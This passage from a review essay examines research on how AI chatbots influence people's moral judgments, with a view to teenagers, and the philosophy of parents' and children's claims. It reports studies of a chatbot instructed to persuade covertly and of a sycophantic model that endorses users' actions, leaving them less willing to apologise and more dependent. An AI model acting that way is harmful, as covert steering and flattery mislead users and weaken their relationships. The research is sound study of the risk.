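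The chatbot's instructions also bear on the prediction that a confidant who asks questions will widen exploration. The researchers told it to be respectful, to raise its points through questions and comparisons, to end each turn with a question, and never to reveal which way it was leading. Participants could easily have taken it for a good listener. They found it no more or less convincing than the chatbot that talked about pets, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them. The evidence for that is only indirect, but the experiment suggests that questions can steer people as well as help them think.

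### Rules and outcomes

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression by choosing at random which moral approach the chatbot would take. They built two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never deliberately harming an innocent person, and the other from outcomes, favouring whatever does the most good overall. In their first study, 124 adults judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

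The researchers used two kinds of dilemma to measure concern for rules separately from concern for outcomes. In an invented pair, for example, you could push a man off an overloaded lifeboat to save ten others in one dilemma and to keep the luggage dry in the other. Someone who cares only about outcomes would push him to save the others but not to keep the luggage dry, while someone who cares only about rules would not push him in either case.

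The outcome score is the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the harm does little good, minus the share they reject when it does a lot of good. The rule score is the share they reject when the harm does a lot of good, divided by 1 minus the outcome score. With ten dilemmas of each kind, one person's answers might change like this (the figures are invented):

| | Rejects harm that does little good | Rejects harm that does a lot of good | Outcome score | Rule score |
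|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any conversation | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| If the rule-based model persuades her | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| If the outcome-based model persuades her | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The two groups had almost identical scores at the start. Straight after the conversations, those who had talked to the rule-based model had higher rule scores than the other group (d = 0.90), and those who had talked to the outcome-based model had higher outcome scores (d = 0.98). Much of the effect remained two weeks later, when the differences were 0.53 for rule scores and 0.73 for outcome scores. At a d of 0.53, about 70 per cent of the higher group would score above the lower group's average.

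Lyu and colleagues think participants had internalised the models' arguments, but the final dilemmas were the same 20 that participants had already discussed. Someone who had discussed the lifeboat dilemma with a chatbot and decided not to push anyone overboard might simply remember that decision a fortnight later and stick to it. To find out whether participants had come to care more about rules in general, the researchers would have had to give them dilemmas they hadn't seen before.

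Their second study, of 274 Americans, partly addressed this by asking about 11 policies that the models had not discussed and including a group that used no chatbot. Those who had talked to the rule-based model again had higher rule scores than that group (d = 0.77), and people with higher rule scores were less supportive of almost every policy. These policies included both abortion rights and the torture of terrorists, so the pattern was not simply a shift to the left or right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a stronger concern for rules makes people wary of approving anything new that might be wrong. The outcome-based model raised outcome scores but had no such indirect effect on support for any policy.

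The policy result doesn't establish that talking to the rule-based model made people oppose these policies. It combines the model's effect on rule scores with the link between rule scores and policy views. The researchers randomised who talked to the model, so the model probably did raise rule scores. But they didn't randomise who had a high rule score within each group, so something else may explain the link with policy views. Religious participants, for instance, may both reject harm in dilemmas and oppose abortion, without the first view causing the second.

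### Verdicts, reasons and agreement

People may follow a verdict whether or not it comes with reasons. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 adults a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. They also showed them an answer from ChatGPT that advised either for or against pushing him. When the answer included reasons, 70 per cent of those advised to push thought pushing was right, compared with 27 per cent of those advised against it. When the answer gave only the verdict, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent. Advice from an unnamed "moral advisor" had much the same effect as advice from ChatGPT.

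Krügel and colleagues suggest that people want to escape from a dilemma and take whatever way out they are offered. Facts did make political persuasion more effective, but there is a lot to learn about a housing policy and almost nothing to learn about the man on the bridge. Many of the private questions that teenagers ask, such as whether to forgive a friend, are probably more like the bridge dilemma. To leave the decision to the teenager, an assistant would then have to withhold its verdict, because adding reasons would not make her any freer to decide. Krügel and colleagues used ChatGPT's answers from December 2022, and report that it later stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

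Advice can also influence people by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with an AI model for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic model, set to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial assistants do, and the others talked to a model that endorsed them less readily. On seven-point scales, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. In another experiment, 804 people read advice about somebody else's quarrel, and the effects were larger, at about 2 and 1.4 points.

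The type of advice made a difference in these experiments, but everyone got advice from AI, so the results don't show whether the sycophantic model made people more stubborn than they would have been without advice, or the other model made them more conciliatory. If the girl's joke about confirmation class hurts her friend, and an assistant tells her that the joke was harmless and her friend is too sensitive, she may be less inclined to apologise than if it had asked how her friend took it. She might also like the assistant better for saying so. Participants rated the sycophantic model's answers more highly, trusted it more and were readier to use it again.

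This gives some support to the prediction that an agreeable confidant will narrow exploration. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, so users had fewer reasons to consider it. Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the written advice sounded human or machine-like, and sycophancy affected users in both styles, so a friendly tone doesn't seem to be the cause. But they didn't separate sympathy for users' feelings from agreement with their conclusions, which a fair test of the prediction would need to do.

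### Who changes their mind

People who are unsure of a moral judgment seem to give it up more easily. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues asked 130 younger and older adults in Japan to judge the bridge dilemma and a milder one, in which pulling a switch kills one person to save five. ChatGPT then argued against whatever each participant had decided. About 37 per cent reversed their judgment on the bridge and 32 per cent on the switch. Participants were more likely to reverse if they had been less confident or had found the question harder, but general trust in AI made no difference. Every participant faced a counterargument, so some may have reversed only because they thought about the question a second time.

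Trust did matter in the Talk2AI study, perhaps because the study measured a different outcome. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults discuss climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they were of their original position and how much the conversation had changed their views. Their conviction mostly stayed near its starting level, while their ratings of how much their views had changed varied more and were higher among people who trusted AI. Carrillo and colleagues think these ratings reflect a feeling of having been influenced more than a lasting change of belief.

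Talk2AI is the only one of these experiments with repeated conversations over several weeks, and it found little sign that participants' convictions weakened. But it had no control group, so we can't tell whether they would have become more or less convinced without the conversations. The website also offered participants ready-made replies that challenged the model, such as asking whether it was sure, which may have helped them keep their views.

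Loneliness may not make people easier to sway, even if it makes them more likely to confide. In *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) asked 354 Korean adults to estimate things such as the length of a stranger's stride, and to judge more subjective matters such as the mood of a painting. Participants then saw four opinions labelled with either human names or the names of AI services. The opinions were identical, but participants moved somewhat more towards those labelled as AI. Lonelier participants moved less towards the AI opinions than others did, while loneliness made no difference to how far they moved towards the human ones. A lonely teenager who has confided in one assistant for months might respond differently, since these participants had no relationship with the AI services whose names they saw.

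### Children and teenagers

Experiments with robots and animated characters have tested participants closer to teenagers' ages, but on questions less related to morality. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026), in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, summarise earlier research in which children under ten tended to conform to robots, while adults resisted in many studies, though not all. To see whether adolescents would fall in between, they tested 22 secondary-school pupils on a kind of geometry problem the pupils knew from class. Each pupil worked with a robot and produced evidence for the right answer. The robot then argued for a wrong one.

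Three pupils accepted the wrong answer at once, 11 accepted it after a debate, and 8 held out. With so few pupils, the true share who would accept it could plausibly be anywhere between about 40 and 80 per cent. Even so, it is striking that pupils gave up a correct answer they had good grounds for. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest, as hypotheses for larger studies, that pupils who are confident in maths may resist more and that those who often use chatbots may resist less.

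The pupils had some reason to take the robot seriously, because a machine might well know more geometry than they do. It is uncertain whether they would defer to it as readily on a moral question. Lee and colleagues found that adults conformed less on subjective questions than on objective ones, whoever the opinions came from. A teenager might therefore resist more than these pupils did if they see right and wrong as a matter of personal judgment, but perhaps not if they think that moral questions have correct answers and that the assistant has read everything.

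*Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2023) measured risk-taking behaviour in 113 adolescents, most of them about 17. They played a computer game in which each press of a key inflates a balloon and earns points, until the balloon bursts. They played alone and also with an on-screen character that either encouraged risk or urged caution. Those who heard "be careful" and similar phrases pressed the key about 10 per cent less than when they played alone. Encouragement made no difference, and neither did whether the character looked like a human or a robot.

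The result is mildly reassuring, since the teenagers followed cautious advice and ignored reckless advice. But those who heard the cautious advice also scored about a quarter fewer points, so caution was not clearly the better choice in this game. The teenagers may have ignored the reckless advice because they were already taking as much risk as they wanted. The characters followed a script and could not discuss anything, so hearing their advice was more like hearing a voice in a video game than talking with an assistant.

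None of these three results tests the prediction that influence is greatest in early adolescence, because nobody compared 12-year-olds with 17-year-olds. The Japanese experiment did compare age groups, and older adults tended to reverse their judgments more, especially if they had lower cognitive scores and were judging the bridge dilemma. So the decline Knoll and colleagues found in the influence of human opinions between childhood and adulthood may not hold for arguments from AI, or may not continue into old age.

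### From a shifted judgment to a changed value

Many of these experiments used a chatbot instructed to persuade, which an ordinary assistant is not. The girl's assistant told her that some doubters stay in their religion and others leave, and it had no instruction to move her towards either. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues are more relevant to her. The two models used by Lyu and colleagues changed people's answers by applying a consistent moral outlook to one dilemma after another. A company that gives its assistant such an outlook has done something similar, though usually less starkly. The sycophantic model used by Cheng and colleagues had its effect by agreeing with people only as often as assistants already did.

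Teenagers also differ from the participants in these experiments in ways that could make an assistant more or less influential. Most participants discussed subjects that researchers had chosen, and had little reason to care about the answer. Teenagers who confide in an assistant often care a great deal, which may make them readier to listen to a good argument but also quicker to notice a bad one. They may also hear the other side from their families, whereas the experiments gave participants no one else to talk to.

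An assistant's influence may not keep building over years of use, because each conversation's effect may fade before the next one. In the British study, about 60 per cent of the effect had gone after a month. If effects always faded at that rate, an assistant that pushed a teenager one point in the same direction every week would move her about 5 points in total, however long she kept using it. The total would be higher if the fading slowed after the first few weeks, and lower if she got used to the assistant's arguments or the direction of its advice changed. This rough calculation suggests that a small, consistent push would matter more than a single persuasive conversation.

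All of these results concern judgments rather than values. Teng and colleagues measured verdicts on eight acts, although their title refers to "moral values". If the participants whom the chatbot made more lenient had come to care less about fairness, they might also have wanted lighter punishments, but the punishments they wanted were not significantly lighter. They may have valued fairness as much as before and decided that the manager had been under pressure to promote his relative. Lyu and colleagues came closer to measuring values because their scores cover many situations. None of these experiments checked whether neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle also changed, or whether the change lasted for months.

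Repeated judgments might still change a value indirectly, by changing how a teenager behaves. Grusec described a study in which children's behaviour predicted later changes in their values. If an assistant tells the girl after every quarrel that she was right, she may apologise less often, and after a few years she may come to think that apologising isn't very important. An assistant that regularly asks how her friend felt could have the opposite effect. Cheng and colleagues measured only what people intended to do after one conversation, so the later steps are a guess. Researchers could test some of these steps without persuading any teenager of anything. They could give one group an assistant that asks about the other person, let another group keep the assistant they already use, and follow both groups' quarrels through a school year.

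## Tests of which values assistants express

If ordinary assistants have a consistent moral outlook, as Lyu and colleagues' chatbots did, they could influence teenagers as those chatbots influenced adults. Researchers have tested assistants for such an outlook with questionnaires, dilemmas and requests for advice, and the results depend a good deal on the method.

### Questionnaires, dilemmas and free answers

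The most common questionnaire is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. One question lists ten or eleven qualities that children can learn at home, including independence, religious faith and obedience, and asks people to choose up to five. Researchers combine this question with nine others to place each country on a map (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*). One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with tolerance, equality and quality of life, which researchers call self-expression. Researchers can place a model on the same map by asking it the same questions.

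Other researchers use a questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten values, or build dilemmas around them. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions, each expressing one of the ten values. Ten models and 47 American adults then chose among four actions at a time. A model or person that often chose the action expressing tradition, for example, got a high score for tradition.

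Researchers can also label the values in an assistant's replies to real users, as *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) did with Claude. These replies are the closest to what a teenager reads, but *STONIC* (2026) points out that the result depends on who or what does the labeling. Multiple-choice tests avoid that problem, though the order of the options can affect the answers.

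The methods can give different results for the same assistant, as in this invented example. A researcher describes someone who thinks it is important to keep up the family's religious customs and asks an assistant to rate from 1 to 6 how much it resembles that person. The assistant answers 2. The same evening, the girl who doubted her prayers writes that her grandmother has already bought her a confirmation dress and that she can't sleep. The assistant suggests going through with the ceremony for her grandmother's sake or asking the priest for another year. This reply gives tradition considerably more weight than the rating would suggest.

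Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that eight open-source models expressed different values in questionnaires than in their likely replies to real questions. They took 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, forums or an advice column, each with five possible replies that earlier research had linked to particular values, and calculated how likely each model was to write each reply. Two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and the likely replies was only about 0.3. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the likely replies than in the longer questionnaire.

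One explanation is that the questionnaire makes it obvious which value each item measures, so a model can give the answer that sounds best. When Song and colleagues disguised the items, the models answered less consistently. People are not very consistent either. In the study of Reddit dilemmas, their questionnaire answers correlated with their choices at about 0.4, compared with about 0.3 for models. A questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of what an assistant will tell a worried teenager.

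### Which countries' answers assistants resemble

Early studies found that OpenAI's GPT models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). When researchers named a country in the question, later versions answered more like people there in 71 to 81 per cent of cases.

Many newer models still lean this way. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries and found that five of the models were closest to the United States. The models made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were furthest from China's values. In 2026 The Economist gave 25 leading models the World Values Survey, according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026). Most were on the self-expression side of the map, but Tunguz, who described the results on his blog, was surprised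 by how far apart they were. GPT-4o, from San Francisco, and DeepSeek R1, from Hangzhou, were in almost the same position, while two DeepSeek models were at opposite ends of the traditional-secular axis.

A girl in Cairo might hope to get a more local answer by writing in Arabic or saying where she lives. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested both with 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 countries. They first measured the gap between local people's answers and each model's answers in English with no country mentioned. The table shows roughly how much of that gap each change closed, calculated from their averages. A minus sign means the answers moved further away.

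| Change to the question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in the local language | −1% | −3% | 3% | −11% |
| User says which country they are from | 2% | 6% | 10% | −2% |
| Model predicts a local person's answer | 21% | 6% | 20% | 11% |

Other studies seem to disagree about the effect of language. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) concluded that language can steer models towards a country's opinions. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, put 260 survey questions to four models in English and Chinese, and found that the language affected the answers more than the choice of model did. But a change of language can alter a model's answers without bringing them closer to those of local people, which is what Wedgwood and colleagues found on average. *Clash of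 Languages* (2026) also found that answers on political topics shifted with the language, but the direction of the shift depended on the topic.

GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen evidently had more information about local opinion than they used when a user only mentioned a country. This may be reasonable, since a girl who says she is Egyptian has not asked for the average Egyptian's view. The information is also slightly out of date. Daryani and colleagues asked four more recent models to describe 40 countries, and the models placed most countries near their latest survey position but several years behind it. Even an accurate national average may not fit the girl's family, because families within one culture can differ more from each other than cultures do.

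### Moral verdicts when the story is retold

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether models judge the same quarrel consistently. They used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault. Another model then rewrote the posts, and the four judged them again.

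Small edits, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. That is no more than chance would produce, because the models gave a different verdict in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when they were shown an identical post again. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27 per cent of the verdicts. A teenager who says she is asking about "a friend" may therefore get a different verdict from one who says the story is about herself.

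Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the least stable, changing in 54 per cent of the comparisons, while verdicts against the other person changed in only 9 per cent. This instability matters for family quarrels, where a worried mother and a daughter who wants privacy may both be behaving reasonably.

The instructions affected the verdicts more than the story did. Asking a model to explain itself before giving its verdict, instead of afterwards, changed 23 per cent of verdicts. When the researchers sent only the post, as an ordinary user would, the share of answers that put the narrator alone at fault fell from 38 to 9 per cent. About a fifth of the answers contained no verdict, and many of the rest offered sympathy and practical advice. The researchers had chosen posts to give a balance of verdicts, so these are not the rates in everyday use. Verdicts were also hard to infer from free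 answers. Two human raters agreed on the exact category for only 66 per cent of answers, though they agreed on whether the narrator was to blame at all for 89 per cent.

Some assistants readily give verdicts when the user asks for one, even without instructions to choose a category. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) presented four models with 690 invented everyday conflicts and asked questions such as "Was I wrong?" No model refused to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65 per cent of the time, while the other three more often offered a view of the situation without saying who was wrong.

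These results count against the idea that an assistant applies one settled moral outlook to everything. Both studies used older models, and newer ones may be steadier, but four models designed to reason at length before answering still changed 19 per cent of their verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests. The changes fairly consistently favoured the narrator. When a change in the instructions altered whether a model blamed the narrator, it cleared the narrator about four times as often as it shifted blame onto them. If assistants treat teenagers' stories in the same way, they will tend to side with the teenager because she is the one telling the story, whatever their view of parents.

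### Quarrels between teenagers and parents

No test found so far has measured whether assistants side with teenagers or with their parents, and whether this varies by culture. The closest evidence is in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as if from users in ten countries. In one, a student is failing a degree that their parents chose and borrowed to pay for, and wants to leave it for something they love. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad but ageing parents at home. Most of the people in the dilemmas are clearly adults.

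Two other models scored the advice from 1 (putting family and community first) to 5 (putting the individual first). Advice to an American user averaged 4.2. When users wrote in English but said they came from one of the other nine countries, the average was 3.7. It was about 3.1 for Indian users, near the midpoint, and 3.8 for Nigerians. So the models adapted to a stated country, but the advice still mostly favoured the individual. The scoring models knew where each user came from, which may have affected their scores.

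Jeripity Venkata also reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than people's values in the same countries, but that figure is unreliable. It is based partly on comparing advice about an arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce. It also uses scores for attitudes to authority that are the lowest possible for China and the highest possible for Mexico, which could be literally true only if everyone surveyed in each country had given the same extreme answer.

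A more direct test is a single dilemma in *C-VARC* (2025) that set a child's preferences against a parent's authority. Answers from GPT-4o and the Llama, Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek models favored the child, while answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the parent. *C-VARC* picked this dilemma from nearly 11,000 to illustrate disagreement between models, so the result can't show which side models usually favor.

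Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote questions as children aged 7 to 11 might ask them, and told 13 models that the child lived in China, India, Nigeria or Pakistan. Another model scored how well the answers suited each country. Every model did best for Nigeria, and most did worst for India or Pakistan. The scores reflect how well advice fits local expectations and don't measure whose side it takes. Fitting in with the family is not always right, for example when a parent or relative might be harming the child. Of 65 answers to questions about such cases, a quarter recommended going to a parent or relative without qualification, and fewer than a third clearly recommended an adult who was not involved.

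Two other projects supply parts of the missing test. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote simulated teenagers to test how chatbots handle mental health, varying how the teenager behaved while keeping the facts of each case the same. *CultureConverse* (2026) simulates longer conversations with users in East and Southeast Asia, some about duties to parents or having a partner of another faith, but it is not specifically about teenagers.

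A suitable test could combine these methods. Researchers would write five conflicts, about obedience, religion, dating, careers and duty to relatives, and set each in six kinds of family, including religious and secular families in the same country. Simulated teenagers aged 13, 15 and 17 would describe each conflict over several turns, and in a second version the parent would describe it. Comparing the two versions would show whether the assistant favours the teenager or whoever is writing to it. Running each of the 180 combinations ten times would show how much the answers vary by chance.

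Parents and teenagers from the communities concerned should rate the replies without knowing which assistant wrote them. They could judge whether each reply took a side, described the other person's reasons fairly and left the teenager room to decide. Some cases, such as a forced marriage, should have a clear right answer, because an assistant that stayed even-handed there would fail the teenager. Researchers should also test the version teenagers use, since its instructions may change the replies.

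### Whether one outlook could make a generation more alike

An assistant used by millions of teenagers may influence them all in the same direction, whereas different grandmothers influence their grandchildren in different directions. This shared influence would not necessarily make teenagers' values more alike. Suppose two girls rate the importance of tradition at 2 and 6 on a six-point scale. If an assistant's advice lowers both ratings by half a point, the girls care less about tradition but differ as much as before. If it instead moves each rating a tenth of the way towards the assistant's own position, say 3, the ratings become 2.1 and 5.7, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.6.

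The strongest evidence that assistants express similar values comes from the Reddit dilemmas. Across thousands of choices, all ten models, five American and five Chinese, favoured Schwartz's values in almost identical proportions, with correlations of 0.99 or more. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, but each person answered only about 107 questions, so chance made people look more different than they are. The models' average also matched the human average almost perfectly. An assistant that gave everyone the average person's answer would probably not change the average much, but it could draw people with unusual values towards it.

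Models with similar totals can also disagree about particular cases. At least two models chose differently in 65 per cent of the *C-VARC* dilemmas, and pairs of models agreed on only 71 per cent of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's original posts. This variety protects teenagers less if most of them use the same assistant, as American teenagers tend to. Sycophancy may do more to preserve their differences, because an assistant that agrees with both a devout girl and a sceptical one leaves their views unchanged or pushes them further apart.

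University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that chatbots expose people to a much smaller range of knowledge than a basic web search does. But that study concerned knowledge, and people can share facts while disagreeing about what matters. Earlier media also give some reason to doubt that chatbots will make people's values more alike. Daryani and colleagues cite research in which countries' values grew further apart over the past four decades, even as television and the internet spread widely. Most of that period came before assistants, though, and the research compared countries, so teenagers within a country could still have become more alike.

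To test directly whether assistants make teenagers' values more alike, researchers would have to measure how much those values vary, as well as their average. They could survey the same teenagers every year and compare those who confide in an assistant with similar teenagers who don't. If assistants have this effect, the answers of those who confide should converge faster, especially on subjects their families never discuss.

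## The claims of parents, cultures and adolescents

If an assistant did lead the girl who doubted her prayers to care less about tradition, we would still need to ask whether this wronged her or her family. Her parents have some claim to shape her values, and perhaps so does their church, but at 15 she also has a claim to make up her own mind. Philosophers have argued about such claims for decades, mostly with younger children in mind. Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, even uses "child" in a sense that excludes teenagers. Arguments about a 5-year-old therefore need some adjustment before they apply to the girl.

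### What parents may pass on

Parents give orders, and may enforce them, in ways that would count as oppression between adults. *Special Agents* concludes that their authority needs a justification. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift find one in "familial relationship goods", the benefits that only a close relationship between parent and child provides. In *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity* (2015), they describe parents' rights as the minimum that such a relationship needs. Swift, in *Parents’ Rights, Children’s Religion*, applies this to religion in four steps:

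1. To grow up emotionally healthy and able to think for themselves, children need adults who both love them and have authority over them.
2. This works only if parents can be spontaneous and let their children see what they care about, which is bound to influence the children.
3. Parents have authority for the child's sake, so it extends only as far as the relationship requires.
4. Parents may therefore share their religion with their children, but may not use their authority to steer children towards it because they think it is true.

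On this view, the girl's father may take her to church so that she understands what matters to him, but that aim wouldn't justify making her go every week for years. Moral rules are different because they concern how we treat other people. Swift thinks parents have a duty to teach these rules, so the mother who wanted her son to own up to scraping a neighbour's car was doing what a parent should.

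Other philosophers give parents more freedom to shape their children's values. William Galston counts raising children by one's own convictions as part of "expressive liberty", the freedom to live by one's own idea of what gives life meaning. A devout couple remain devout as parents, and bringing up their daughter in the faith may be the most important thing they ever do. Swift replies that people can express themselves in many ways that don't involve controlling another human being. He imagines robots that could raise children slightly better than parents do. We might still prefer parents, because caring for a child is a unique part of many people's lives, but a wish to pass on one's religion would be a poor reason to reject the robots.

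Swift's reply is less convincing for parents who believe their daughter will be damned if she leaves the church. If they love her, they can hardly help trying to keep her in it. He accepts that such parents can't give her the love she needs without exceeding their rights, and he would partly excuse them. This is awkward, because he still faults them for doing what love seems to require.

Hohl distinguishes influence from control. Parents may try to convince a child of their religion because they believe it, as long as they encourage questions, tell the truth, respect other views, don't punish disagreement and don't make the child profess what she doesn't believe. They could tell their daughter why they hope she will be confirmed, but couldn't make her go through with it. One objection is that parents have so much power over children that any persuasion amounts to control. Hohl answers that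 parents must also let other adults, whom they don't control, have a real influence on the child. Atheist parents would have to let a Christian neighbour argue for Christianity, though they could keep her away from anyone who taught harmful views.

### Whether parents may enrol children at all

Clayton (2013), in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, allows parents less. On a common liberal view, the state shouldn't promote a religion that some of its citizens reject, because people don't choose the state they are born into and it can force them to obey. Clayton extends this argument to parents, since children don't choose their families and parents also force them to do things. He adds that it matters morally if a grown woman objects to how her parents raised her, that parents can't know in advance whether their daughter will come to reject their religion, and that they can raise her well without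 enrolling her in it. He concludes that they have a weighty reason not to enroll her, and he thinks it equally wrong for atheists to encourage a young child to reject religion.

One objection is that a state overrides convictions its citizens already hold, whereas a small child has none. Clayton replies that the child will form convictions later and can then look back and object. According to Hohl, Clayton compares parents who enrol a child to a surgeon who reshapes a comatose patient's nose without waiting for him to wake up. Hohl finds the comparison misleading because children ask questions, argue and form values throughout the years in which Clayton wants parents to wait.

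Clayton (2025), in *Independence for Children*, holds that children become entitled to follow their own conceptions of religion and of a good life as they develop, so the girl doesn't have to wait until adulthood to object. If he is right that even parents may not enrol a child in a contested doctrine, a company has less excuse for doing so. That would rule out an assistant that promoted faith. It would also rule out one that taught teenagers to put their own fulfilment ahead of their families, because that is a contested doctrine too.

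### The right to an open future

In 1980, Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". Millum's *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future* reconstructs the argument, starting from adults' rights to make certain choices for themselves, such as whether to practise a religion. Children will have these rights when they grow up, and other people can violate them in advance. Feinberg's example is cutting off the legs of a baby who can't yet walk. He concluded that adults must keep important choices open until the child is able to make them.

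Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no upbringing keeps every option open, because pursuing one possibility in depth means giving up others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* points out that a child who trains intensively as a musician may lose the chance of other careers. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. A father hardly wrongs his daughter by declining the baptism, even though he permanently closes that option to her.

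Most of Feinberg's defenders reply that children need only a reasonable range of options. Millum finds this plausible, but points out that someone must then decide which options matter, and Feinberg's argument provides no way to decide. He also doubts that anyone can violate a small child's autonomy in advance, since respecting autonomy means respecting what a person decides now. In a later paper, *No right to an open future*, Millum concludes that whatever is sound in the idea rests on children's interests or on other, less controversial rights. His doubt about small children applies less to the girl, because he thinks a child who can partly think for herself already deserves some of the respect we owe an adult.

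Millum's most important point for assistants is the distinction between what people want and what they are able to choose. Persuading a woman to leave her church doesn't violate her rights, so it is hard to see how persuading a child could violate the rights she will have as an adult. An assistant mostly influences what a teenager wants. A girl who stops caring about confirmation can still be confirmed at 30. The right to an open future matters more in rarer cases, such as when an assistant encourages a 16-year-old to leave school.

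### Minority cultures and the virtue of deference

The philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that people choose how to live from the options their culture makes meaningful to them, so they are worse off if it disappears. A small culture survives only if enough children learn its language and customs. But a community's need for new members doesn't give it a right to any particular child, and a 17-year-old who leaves a village of 300 people wrongs nobody. So that need alone doesn't mean that outsiders shouldn't draw children away.

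A better defence is based on the child's own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that thinking for oneself requires steadfastness, which children learn best by growing up in a settled way of life such as a religion. This would justify immersing a child in her parents' culture, though not in every part of it. A girl who is taught that women should obey their husbands may become steadfast, but the teaching undermines her equality.

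Communitarians such as Michael Sandel question whether people can stand back from all their attachments and choose among them. Being a granddaughter and a member of a parish may be part of who the girl is, so it might make little sense to ask what she would want apart from those roles. Liberals can reply that she can question some of her attachments while relying on others. For example, she can question her faith while taking her love for her grandmother for granted, and later perhaps do the reverse.

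Deference means giving weight to the wishes or norms of a family or culture because they are theirs, in addition to any weight given to the reasons offered for them. Liberals tend to see it as something children outgrow, while Confucians see it as part of an adult's good character. The *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers, describes respect for parents and elders as the root of humaneness. Roughly, the reasoning is that people become good through practice in particular relationships, beginning with the family. A daughter who sometimes gives way without being convinced is practising gratitude and self-restraint. Critics object that deference has always demanded the most from women and the young, and that it leaves them defenceless against a bad parent. Confucians can answer that deference never meant simple obedience. The *Analects* advises a son to object gently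 when his parents are wrong, and the *Xunzi*, a later Confucian text, says he should follow what is right rather than his father.

Suppose the girl is willing to be confirmed for her grandmother's sake. Clayton would worry about the pressure on her. A Confucian might admire her willingness but hesitate because she would have to publicly profess beliefs she doesn't hold. If an assistant tells her she only lacks the confidence to say no, it has taken a side in this dispute, probably without her noticing.

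### What the law says

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) recognizes all of these claims. Most countries have ratified it, but the United States has not. It binds governments rather than companies or parents, so the last column below shows only how its principles might apply to the girl.

| Article | What it provides | How it might apply to the girl |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Parents may guide a child in ways that suit the child's "evolving capacities" | Her parents have less say at 15 than they had at 8 |
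| 12 | Children may express views on matters affecting them, and these count according to age and maturity | Her parents should ask what she thinks about confirmation |
| 14 | Children have freedom of thought, conscience and religion, with guidance from parents | The faith is hers to accept or reject, though her parents may advise her |
| 16 | No arbitrary or unlawful interference with a child's privacy or correspondence | Someone who reads her conversations needs a good reason |
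| 29 | Education should foster respect for the child's parents, culture and values, and for other civilisations | Learning about other beliefs shouldn't mean learning contempt for her family's |
| 30 | Children from minorities may share in their community's culture and religion | If her church is a minority, she has a right to take part in it |

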